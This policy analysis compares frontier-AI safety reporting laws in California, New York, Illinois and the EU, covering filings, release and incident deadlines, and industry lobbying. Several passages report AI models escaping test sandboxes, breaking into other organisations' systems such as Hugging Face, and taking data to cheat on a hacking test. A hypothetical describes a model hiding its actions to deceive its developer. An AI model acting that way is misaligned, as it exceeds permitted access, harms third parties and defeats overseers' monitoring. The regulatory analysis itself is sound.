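# Enforcing mandatory safety reporting when frontier AI models are released

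## The reporting duties and who enforces them

Mandatory safety reporting requires the developer of a highly capable AI model to tell the public or a government office what it knows about the model's dangers, usually when the model is released. California adopted the first such law in the United States, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes comparable duties through its AI Act. Under all four laws, the developer normally decides whether to release a model. Enforcement therefore consists largely of checking whether the developer produced the required documents on time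 and whether their contents are true.

### Which models and which companies

All three state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations, meaning single steps of arithmetic. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of SB 53 in a database of AI laws, includes in that count any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which are further rounds of training that adjust a model's behaviour. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its original training run and 3 × 10^25 in later training would therefore exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

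SB 53 uses computing power as a proxy for danger. A developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. This is harder for outsiders to tell, because the report required at release need not state how much computing power the training took. If a developer publishes no report, it may have broken the law, or its model may be below the threshold. The legislature seems to have anticipated this problem. By January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions and must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the act.

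Anyone who trains a frontier model, or begins to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory inside a big corporate group therefore counts the group's revenue. An independent start-up with billions in investment but few paying customers may fall below the threshold even if it is training an equally capable model.

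This second threshold also determines which developers can be fined for missing or false reports. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report at release and notify the state of serious incidents, but SB 53 applies these fines only to large frontier developers. The same limit appears in the amended New York text from the New York State Senate (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

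These state laws address a narrow danger. They define "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Biased hiring decisions and leaks of personal data fall outside the definition, however many people they affect.

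### The four kinds of filing

A *safety framework*, which the statutes call a "frontier AI framework", is a standing document that describes how a company handles catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers need one. SB 53 lists ten subjects for it, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and the protection of model weights, the numerical parameters needed to run a copy of the model. The company, not the state, sets the thresholds. It publishes them and must then comply with them, because a breach of its own framework is a breach of the act. This rewards vague drafting, since vague commitments are hard to breach. New York's list of subjects is the same, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the frameworks that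 the two states require as identical. However, New York requires a description "in detail" of how the company handles each subject, and California's text lacks those words.

A developer must publish a *transparency report* for each new frontier model, or substantially modified version of an old one, before or when it deploys the model. Every frontier developer must include the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use, a website and a way to contact the company. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the safety framework. Developers may put all this in a system card, the technical document that many of them already issue with a new model. In the European Union, the corresponding document is the *Model Report*, which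 is more detailed and goes to the regulator.

The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to an outside laboratory mainly for evaluation does not count, and neither does using it inside the company. A developer could therefore run a powerful model internally for months before a transparency report was due.

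A *periodic risk summary* covers part of that gap. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large frontier developer sends the state a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. California lets the developer specify the alternative schedule, while in New York the responsible office has to agree to it.

An *incident report* follows an event. The state laws define a critical safety incident in four ways:

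- unauthorised access to model weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

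The developer has 15 days to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, with a shorter limit when lives are in imminent danger.

The definition excludes many events that the public would call incidents. Theft of a model's weights is not reportable under the first item unless someone is hurt. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access from test environments to other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI and Meta made similar disclosures. If such an intrusion causes no injury and no damage on a catastrophic scale, the developer must report it only if the model also deceived the developer in the way the fourth item describes.

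### The four laws compared

The New York entry in the table follows the amended version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) treats the amended version as final. The amendment repealed and replaced the main article of the 2025 act, so summaries from January 2026 may be out of date.

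| Law | Covers | Filings | Recipient | Enforcer | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heaviest duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, transparency report, incident reports, periodic risk summaries | The public, for the framework and transparency report; Office of Emergency Services, for the rest | Attorney General | January 1, 2026 |
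| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same thresholds; models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | The same four, plus a disclosure statement identifying the company | The public; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney General; the new office, for the disclosure statement | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same thresholds | The same four, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly audit report | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General, for incident and audit reports | Attorney General; the agency, for the disclosure statement | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
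| European Union, AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations; no revenue threshold | Safety framework and Model Report (Code signatories); serious incident reports | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate, for incidents | European Commission, through the AI Office | Duties from August 2, 2025; enforcement powers from August 2, 2026 |

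The European threshold is a tenth of the American one, so it covers more models. The AI Act requires providers, in general terms, to assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The voluntary Code of Practice names the documents that signatories produce to meet these duties. A provider that does not sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show its compliance some other way. An American transparency report goes on a public website, where journalists and rival firms can scrutinize it, while a Model Report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers.

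Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out its annual independent audit as the duty that California and New York lack. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from January 2027, and the safety framework and audits from January 2028. The subsection on transparency reports has no delayed date of its own, so as worded, that duty begins in 2027. Yet a large frontier developer must summarise in that report the assessments it made under its safety framework, which Illinois will not require until 2028. This probably matters little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

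Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three states have created a de facto national standard, since developers will offer their models in all of them. This seems right for the content of the reports but less so for enforcement, because a single incident can require a developer to follow three reporting procedures, with different recipients and, in California, a different deadline. But each state allows a federal incident-reporting rule to substitute for its own if the state has designated the federal rule as substantially equivalent or stricter.

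### Reporting compared with licensing

Suppose a large frontier developer tests a new model and finds that it gives useful help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company adds filters, tests again, and concludes that the remaining risk is acceptable under its own safety framework. SB 53 requires the company to publish a summary of the assessment and the result, but it can release the model the same morning, and no official has to read the summary or agree with it before then.

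Under a licensing system, the company would submit the same findings and wait for approval. An agency could ask for more tests, attach conditions or refuse, and releasing the model without approval would be unlawful even if it turned out to be safe. To prove a violation of SB 53, California's Attorney General must instead show that the summary was missing or misleading, or that the company departed from its framework. Poor judgment about an honestly reported risk is not, by itself, a violation.

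New York and Illinois come closer to a licence in one respect. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the administrative costs. The statement identifies the company, its offices, its principal owners and its contact persons, but neither statute makes acceptance of the filing depend on a judgment that the model is safe. This is registration, and it mainly helps enforcers know which companies to monitor and whom to call.

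### Why California divides the work

California's Office of Emergency Services runs the channel for incident reports, reviews those that developers submit, and receives the periodic risk summaries. SB 53 doesn't let the office fine anyone, and only the Attorney General can recover a penalty, by suing.

The act gives no reason for the division, but its findings suggest one. The legislature wrote that timely incident reports enable the government to "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" when a model's advanced capabilities may threaten the public. In an emergency, the office that receives a report has to judge how serious the event is and warn other authorities, whoever is at fault. Deciding whether the developer broke the law takes longer and requires evidence and lawyers. The need for an effective response also helps explain why incident reports are exempt from the state's public records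 law, since the legislature was concerned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response. Developers may also be more candid with an office that cannot sue them, but this is conjecture, and the office may pass their reports to other state agencies.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General has the power to sue but might not see the incident reports, because they go to the emergency office, which may share them but does not have to. Illinois avoids this problem by requiring developers to report incidents to both bodies at once, and New York requires its office to consider forwarding them. California's Attorney General can also use the safety frameworks and transparency reports that developers publish on their websites. Employees who work on critical safety risks can report suspected violations to the Attorney General, and the law protects them from retaliation. The Attorney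 General may still miss an incident that leaves no public trace and that no employee reports.

### A legal duty compared with a voluntary pledge

Companies also make safety commitments that no office enforces. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Trump's term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine describes the accord as having four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend), an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

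The accord calls for an outside audit and a board committee, neither of which California requires under SB 53. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord has no penalties or enforcement mechanism, and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. It also lacks a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", and a signatory that skips its audit may suffer embarrassment. In California, the Attorney General can sue a large frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report.

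The California legislature had already judged voluntary practice insufficient. SB 53's findings acknowledge that the major developers were voluntarily publishing safety frameworks, but state that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The accord itself acknowledges that it may make sense to turn its steps into law at some point.

In the meantime, SB 53 can make a pledge legally binding. If a signatory writes the accord's external audit into its published safety framework, the act requires it to carry out the audit. Falsely claiming in public to have done so could also break the act's ban on materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the company made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

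## Fixing the moment when a report is due

California, New York and Illinois all tie the transparency report to deployment. A legislature could choose another moment, and the choice affects what an authority can do with the report and how long the developer has to wait.

### Four possible due dates

A law could require the report a fixed number of days before release, say 30. Officials could then read it, question the developer and consult outside experts before any customer had the model. If they also had the power to stop a release, they would have time to use it. The requirement could delay release by up to 30 days, depending on how much of that time the developer could spend on work it had to do anyway. But developers may still be adjusting a model and its filters in the last weeks before release, so the report may describe something different from what customers get. The law would have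 to accept outdated reports or restart the 30 days after each change, and developers could not plan a launch if the period kept restarting.

None of the four laws requires a safety report a fixed time before release. California came closest with SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the bill would have required developers to have safety protocols before training a model, and to assess risks and put safeguards in place, subject to outside audit, before releasing it.

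All three state laws let a developer publish the report as late as the moment of release. AGORA's copy of SB 53 and the act of the Illinois General Assembly both require it "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an older one, and New York's wording is the same. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* omits the concurrent option and says the report is due before deployment, while Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* correctly gives both. None of the acts defines "concurrently", and the release rule has no grace period, so on a strict reading a report published six hours after the model is late.

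Under this rule, the developer only has to spend time writing the report, and it can do much of the writing while testing continues. The authority gets no time to read the report before release. It can ask questions, investigate and sue afterward, but customers already have the model, and if the developer has also published the weights for download, later corrections won't reach the downloaded copies. The EU Code of Practice similarly makes the Model Report due when the signatory places the model on the market, though the AI Office may tolerate a delay of up to 15 business days.

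A report due after release does not delay the release, and it can draw on evidence from real use. But by the time officials find a serious problem in it, people already rely on the product. The state laws take this approach to changes in safety frameworks, giving a large frontier developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and explain the change. A company could therefore loosen its framework on Monday, release a model under the new terms on Tuesday and publish the change four weeks later. Until then, anyone checking the transparency report against the published framework would be using an outdated version.

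Finally, a law can require reports on fixed calendar dates. The periodic risk summaries work this way because internal use has no release date to trigger a report. With a three-month cycle, the state learns of a new assessment up to three months after it is made, and about six weeks after on average if assessments are spread evenly. That is too slow for a release report, but a fixed schedule delays no launch and gives officials a steady workload. The European Commission's Code of Practice uses a calendar deadline as a supplement. A signatory must update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, a more capable one will replace it within a month, or it counts as similarly safe to a model already judged safe.

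European law also requires an earlier notice, which does not delay release. Under the AI Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, so the notice can fall due before training is complete. The notice must give the estimated computation, to two significant figures, and explain how the provider estimated it. It need not describe any danger, but it lets the AI Office know well ahead of release which models to expect, so the office can assign staff to read their reports. A state office may first hear of a model on the day the public does, unless a periodic risk summary has already mentioned it. An American legislature could copy this notice to prepare its officials without delaying releases,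 and doing so would place little burden on anyone.

### What starts the duty

Under the state definition of deployment, the duty to report starts once a developer makes a model "available to a third party", even if nobody logs in. The definition sets no minimum number of users and does not require payment or public access.

The acts do not define "third party". They define an affiliate as a company under common control with the developer, but use the term only to add up revenue. It is therefore unclear whether an affiliate counts as a third party, and a large corporate group could use a model widely across its subsidiaries while arguing that it had not yet deployed the model.

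#### A limited preview

Suppose a developer gives twenty companies early access to a new model. If the companies will use it for their own business, such as writing software, the developer has deployed the model and must publish the report by the time access opens. If the recipient is instead a laboratory that will test the model for dangerous capabilities, the exclusion for testing applies and no report is due yet.

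In many previews, customers both get useful work out of the model and report its faults. In California and New York, the exclusion covers access given for the "primary purpose" of developing or evaluating the model, but neither act specifies whether the developer's or the customer's purpose matters. An enforcer would probably look at whether the customers pay, whether their contracts let them use the output commercially, and whether they must give the developer any test results. A developer would have difficulty arguing that a customer is an evaluator if that customer pays the full price and isn't required to give feedback.

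Illinois adds "researching" to the excluded purposes, and there too the model itself must be the object of the research. The exclusion seems to cover a university group that studies how the model reasons, but not a drug company that uses the model to look for new compounds.

#### A staged release

A staged release widens access in steps. The reporting duty starts at the first step that makes the model available to a third party for use. A developer that has published a complete report by then probably doesn't have to report again at later steps if the model stays the same. The state rules apply the duty to new models and modified versions, regardless of audience size.

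The risk may still grow as more people get access to the model. The EU Code lists staged access as an example of a safety mitigation, such as restricting a model to vetted users at first. Opening the model to everyone removes that safeguard without changing the model. A Code signatory has to update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, and wider access could give it such grounds. The state laws have no such rule for transparency reports. A California enforcer would have to argue that a model with fewer access restrictions is a "substantially modified version", which is hard to do if the weights are identical.

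Developers can also release a model country by country. Morrison Foerster points out that New York limits its act to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, while SB 53 has no express geographic limit and may apply to conduct outside California. A developer that launches first in Asia might therefore owe the California report on the day of that launch. The European duty depends on "placing on the market", which means first supplying the model in the Union for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

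#### A minor update

Developers change released models often, and few of the changes deserve a new report. The state laws require one when a model is "substantially modified" but don't define the term. Instead, a large frontier developer must explain in its safety framework how it decides when a modification is big enough to require disclosure, and it must then follow its own test. This gives the company certainty and gives enforcers a written standard to apply, but a company that wants to file few reports can set a high threshold. A smaller frontier developer has no framework, so a court would have to decide what "substantially modified" means.

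Under the acts, training computation includes computation used for "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". This wording treats even ordinary fine-tuning as a material modification, but the release rule refers to substantial changes, so a court might conclude that a change can be material without being substantial. On that reading, a small round of fine-tuning to make answers shorter would add to the computation count but would not require a new report. It would be difficult to argue that further training was not substantial if it made the model much better at finding software vulnerabilities.

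The European Commission's guidelines avoid the question of when a version becomes a new model by treating everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model for its whole life. A new version therefore needs an updated Model Report, not a new one. Under the Code, a provider that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its earlier case for accepting the risks must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before offering the changed version. It then has five business days from internal approval of the update to give the AI Office access to it. This is a better test than "substantially modified" because it depends on whether the old safety argument still holds. The Code's examples of such changes include new tools and more computing power at the time of use, either of which can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights.

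#### Use inside the company

Internal use never triggers the transparency report, however extensive it is, because no third party has access to the model. The state laws instead cover internal use through the confidential periodic summaries and the safety framework. A large frontier developer's framework must address the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight, and must describe how the company reviews its safeguards before using a model extensively internally. The public learns of a particular internal model only if the company chooses to disclose it. In Europe, the Model Report is likewise due when the model goes on the market, but the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk begins with the large pre-training run.

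### Two late reports from 2025

Before SB 53 took effect, developers sometimes released a model first and documented it later. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to users in late March 2025, labelled as experimental. About three weeks later, Google published its model card, a short document on the model's tests and limitations. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August. No state law required either company to publish sooner.

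If either company did this today with a model above 10^26 operations, SB 53 would require it to publish a transparency report, including summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, by the time the first outside users had access. Its only defence would be that it had already published the required items elsewhere on its website, since the act accepts them as part of a larger document. New York and Illinois will impose the same duty from January 1, 2027, and a company that has signed the EU Code must also give the AI Office a Model Report.

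Calling a release experimental would not qualify it for the exclusion, which applies only when the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. People who open a chatbot to draft letters or write code are using the model for their own ends, even if the developer welcomes their feedback. It is less certain that SB 53 would have covered Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, because Google has not published how much computation went into it.

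### Deadlines for incidents

A developer can have its report ready at release because it chooses the release date. Incidents come without warning, so the laws allow some time to find out what happened. The table gives the deadlines in the three state laws and the EU Code.

| Rule | Usual deadline | Event that starts it | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | Discovering the incident | 24 hours |
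| New York | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has | 24 hours |
| Illinois | 72 hours | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | 24 hours |
| EU Code | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Becoming aware of the model's involvement | No separate deadline |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* lists the 72-hour limit as one of the marked differences between New York's law and California's. The shorter deadline is easier to meet than it looks because the first report requires so little information. In Illinois, it consists of the date, the reasons why the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. The developer can file an amended report when it knows more.

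The 24-hour disclosure goes to whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police, which may not be the office that receives incident reports. None of the three acts clearly excuses a developer that has called the police from filing the ordinary report, so a careful company will do both. The 24-hour rule covers danger still ahead, so if a model has contributed to a death and the danger has passed, California's 15-day deadline applies.

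The Code sorts incidents by the harm done. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for a breach of fundamental rights. These deadlines apply even when the signatory only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model caused the harm. If an intruder copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the signatory must report it within five days, but the state laws don't require a report of the theft as such. For a death that poses no further danger, New York and Illinois require a report within three days, while the Code allows ten days to report to the AI Office.

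The Code also calls for more information over time. The initial report covers seven subjects, including the chain of events and the company's response. The signatory then updates the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and files a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of the resolution.

The AI Act requires providers that have not signed the Code to report serious incidents without undue delay, but it sets them no deadline in days. Draft guidance on incident reporting from the European Commission (2025) does not set them one either. It covers high-risk AI systems, a separate category under the Act, and expressly excludes the reporting duty of general-purpose model providers.

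### Why "discovery" is disputed

A company rarely discovers an incident at a single moment. Suppose monitoring software flags odd behaviour by a model on a Monday. An engineer reads the alert on Wednesday and sees that the model has hidden some of its actions. A security team reconstructs the events by the following Tuesday, and on Friday a committee concludes that the model deceived the developer in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, as the legal definition requires. Under California's SB 53, the time allowed for reporting runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", but the law does not define discovering. The company can argue that it discovered the incident on Friday, when the committee reached its conclusion, while the Attorney General can argue that it did so nine days earlier, when the engineer read the alert.

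Both sides have a reasonable case. Applying the definition takes judgment, and a company that had to report every alert would overwhelm the emergency office with false alarms. But if the clock starts only when the company reaches its own conclusion, the company controls the deadline. It can schedule the committee late or ask for more analysis, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it was stalling or being careful.

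The later laws have moved towards a starting point that the developer controls less. Governor Hochul's memo on signing the original New York act in December 2025 described an agreement to count 72 hours from "having made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) kept that starting point and added a second, when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Illinois kept only the reasonable-belief starting point.

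New York's act joins its two starting points with "or" without stating that the earlier one governs, so a developer could argue that meeting either limit is enough. A court should probably reject that reading, because it would make the reasonable-belief test useless against a company that puts off its determination, which is the case where the test matters most.

Illinois has the best wording of the three. An enforcer can use logs and messages to show what the staff knew on a given day, and need not prove that anyone in the company had reached a legal conclusion. But the 72 hours start only when the developer learns the facts, so they may never start for a company with poor monitoring. The Code addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in police and media reports, social media posts and research papers, and to make it easier for users and other companies to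 report them. The Code's deadline can still start late. If a provider reads about a cyberattack on the day it happens but finds out a month later that the attackers used its model, the deadline runs from the later date.

### One model under California and Illinois law

In this example, a large frontier developer releases a model above the threshold in 2028, when all the Illinois duties apply. It opens a preview to selected customers on day 0, releases the model generally on day 14, offers a modified version on day 60, and discovers a critical safety incident on day 70.

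| Day | Event | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Preview for selected customers | Transparency report due, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same, but access mainly for researching the model is also exempt |
| 14 | General release | Report due now if the preview was exempt; otherwise probably no new report | Same |
| 60 | Modified version | New report due if the modification is substantial | Same |
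| 70 | Incident discovered | Report to the Office of Emergency Services by day 85 | Report to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General by day 73 |

In both states, the developer must also alert a suitable authority by day 71 if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The first dispute would be about whether the preview counts as testing. If the company treats it as testing and publishes on day 14, but the Attorney General shows that the customers were mainly doing their own work, the report is two weeks late. The company can avoid this dispute by publishing on day 0. The report would then omit what the company learned from the preview, but neither state requires that information. Illinois also requires the risk summaries to be in a machine-readable format and SB 53 does not, so one document will satisfy both states only if it follows the Illinois rule.

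On day 60, the company's own framework largely determines whether a second report is due. If the framework treats any new training aimed at a dangerous capability as a substantial change, and the new version had such training, the company needs a second report that day and cannot wait to see how customers use the version. If the company decides that no report is due, an enforcer would first compare the change with the framework's test.

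The incident on day 70 is reportable whether it involves the original model, the modified version or a copy never released outside the company, because the incident duty covers all of a developer's frontier models, deployed or not. The date that starts the reporting period is open to challenge. Suppose the safety committee met on day 70, but engineers had already read logs on day 67 that supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred. The Illinois report would then be due on day 70, within hours of the meeting. The California report would be due on day 82 or day 85, depending on how a court interprets "discovering".

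## What developers have asked for on timing

Disputes about timing concern when a law takes effect, when a release report is due, how fast a developer must report an incident, and how often someone must evaluate its models. OpenAI testified for the Illinois bill, which requires a yearly audit, but opposes a Massachusetts proposal for outside evaluations every four months. In California, trade associations failed to loosen the deadlines in SB 53, but the legislature cut back what release reports must contain, which made the reports' deadline easier to meet.

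The associations' requests appear in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for a July 16 hearing that reproduces letters from both sides. The California Chamber of Commerce wrote for a coalition of technology trade groups that opposed the bill unless it was amended. Chamber of Progress, another technology association, opposed it outright. Neither letter attributes a request to a particular company, and the coalition's letter mentions "competing viewpoints in industry", so the letters are poor evidence of what Google, Meta or xAI individually wanted.

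### When the laws take effect

Neither letter contains a request for a later start date, and SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Start dates mattered more for outside audits, because companies could not comply until there were auditors to hire. After his 2024 veto, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, and people who commented on its draft report described the evaluation industry as immature, citing missing standards and evaluators' trouble getting access to models. The Assembly committee's amendments to SB 53 therefore required annual audits only from 2030, and the audit requirement was removed from the final law.

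Illinois will require audits from January 2028. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called the audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few lawyers or none, but the requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford lawyers. His stronger objection was that Illinois was departing from the common standard the industry had hoped to build on the California and New York laws.

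A more general reason for delay is that evidence of catastrophic risk is still limited, so early rules may address the wrong dangers. The committee quotes the International AI Safety Report, a review by nearly 100 experts, which says that waiting could leave society unprepared if capabilities jump suddenly. Limited evidence is a stronger argument against prescriptive safety rules than against reporting, because reports and incident filings supply some of the missing evidence. Waiting for that evidence before requiring them could therefore delay a reporting law for a long time.

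### Reports at release and after incidents

The table compares the version of SB 53 that came out of the July 2025 hearing with the coalition's requests and the law as enacted. The coalition was responding to a slightly earlier draft, which had no audits and no cure period (time for a developer to correct a breach before a penalty applies).

| Subject | Committee's version, July 2025 | Coalition's request | Enacted law |
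|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the release report | Before or at deployment | No separate report; rely on existing model cards | Before or at deployment, but the report can be part of a system card |
| Contents of the release report | Results of risk assessments, the reasoning behind them, and why the developer decided to release | A high-level summary of evaluations and of any outside assessors' involvement | Summaries of assessments and results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
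| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Flexibility when the facts are still unclear | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
| Cure period | 30 days, for the least serious breaches | At least 60 days | None |

The deadline for the release report stayed the same, but the coalition got a shorter report. The committee's version of SB 53 would have required developers to explain how they decided to release a model and to disclose any limits they had placed on outside assessors. The enacted law requires neither. A developer can finish a summary sooner than a full account of its reasoning, so the change relieved some of the time pressure.

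The 60-day cure period would have changed the deadline much more. If a developer released a model without a report and the Attorney General sent a notice a month later, the developer could publish the report three months after release and pay nothing. The legal deadline would still be the day of release, but the developer would face no financial penalty until 60 days after the notice. The coalition said it wanted the law to focus "on compliance and not punishment", and a short cure period for a missing web link or a wrong date would serve that aim. Sixty days is too long when the entire report is missing, because people are using the model throughout that time.

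The coalition conceded that 15 days might be a reasonable deadline for reporting incidents but argued that a developer may not know all the facts by then. California kept the 15 days, while New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. The coalition also argued that a developer cannot report incidents in products that other companies build on its model and that it doesn't control. California's law partly addresses this because the 15 days start only when the developer discovers the incident.

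### OpenAI's request to strengthen SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. It defined these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, to stop models from circumventing the developer's own controls. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) calls OpenAI the first major AI laboratory to seek changes to the law.

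The request followed an attack by OpenAI's own models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, several models in an internal test of hacking ability found an unknown flaw in a server that was supposed to keep them off the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took information that would help them cheat on the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI disclosed the attack on July 21. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that, in California's view, the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

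This outcome follows from how the law defines an incident. Under the enacted law, loss of control over a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The committee's July 2025 draft of SB 53 also counted loss of control that damaged property, including intangible property, so an enforcer could have argued that a break-in at another company's systems qualified. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the original bill, SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047. But the July draft of SB 53 might have been enough for the state to learn of this attack, without a law as broad as SB 1047.

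OpenAI's proposal would fill only part of the gap. SB 53's duty to report incidents already covers unreleased frontier models, although a model partway through training may not yet have used enough computing power to count as one. The proposal would require developers to watch for intrusions but set no deadline for telling the state about them. Unless the legislature also widened the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another attack like the one on Hugging Face and have no duty to report it. OpenAI's definition also requires that confidential information be involved, so it would probably exclude an attack that shut down a company's website without exposing any data.

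Accounts of OpenAI's earlier position differ. Constantin writes that the company once fought SB 53. Diario TI cites an August 2025 letter in which OpenAI asked Newsom to align state rules with federal and international frameworks and warned about the cost of fragmented regulation. The letter did not name SB 53, so Diario TI sees a change of emphasis rather than the withdrawal of a documented objection. Diario TI's reading is the more careful one, though SB 53 was before the legislature at the time and Newsom could hardly have missed the connection. In 2026, OpenAI began calling its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that later form the basis of a national standard.

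The legislature does not appear to have acted on the request before its session ended on August 31, ten days after the post. The overview that opens Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* lists youth safety, advertising, data brokers and AI auditing among the subjects of that session's bills. Mondaq's *California Closes Legislative Session With Significant AI And Privacy Developments* emphasises employment decisions, chatbots and digital replicas. Neither overview mentions SB 53. A small amendment could still have passed inside another bill, but ten days left very little time for that.

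### The Massachusetts proposal for evaluation every four months

The Massachusetts Senate's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes an initial bill that required large frontier developers to have safety frameworks and set up a commission to consider, among other things, whether they should hire outside auditors. On July 23, 2026, the Senate passed a stronger version as part of an economic development package. It would have independent evaluators assess the catastrophic risks of a leading developer's frontier models at least once every 120 days. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development.

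These evaluations differ from the Illinois audit in substance as well as frequency. An Illinois auditor checks once a year whether the company follows its own safety framework and makes the disclosures the law requires. Massachusetts would have a similar yearly compliance review, and would separately let outside evaluators assess the models' potential for harm on the scale that the other state laws call catastrophic, whatever the company's framework says. A developer would therefore undergo about three risk evaluations and one compliance review each year.

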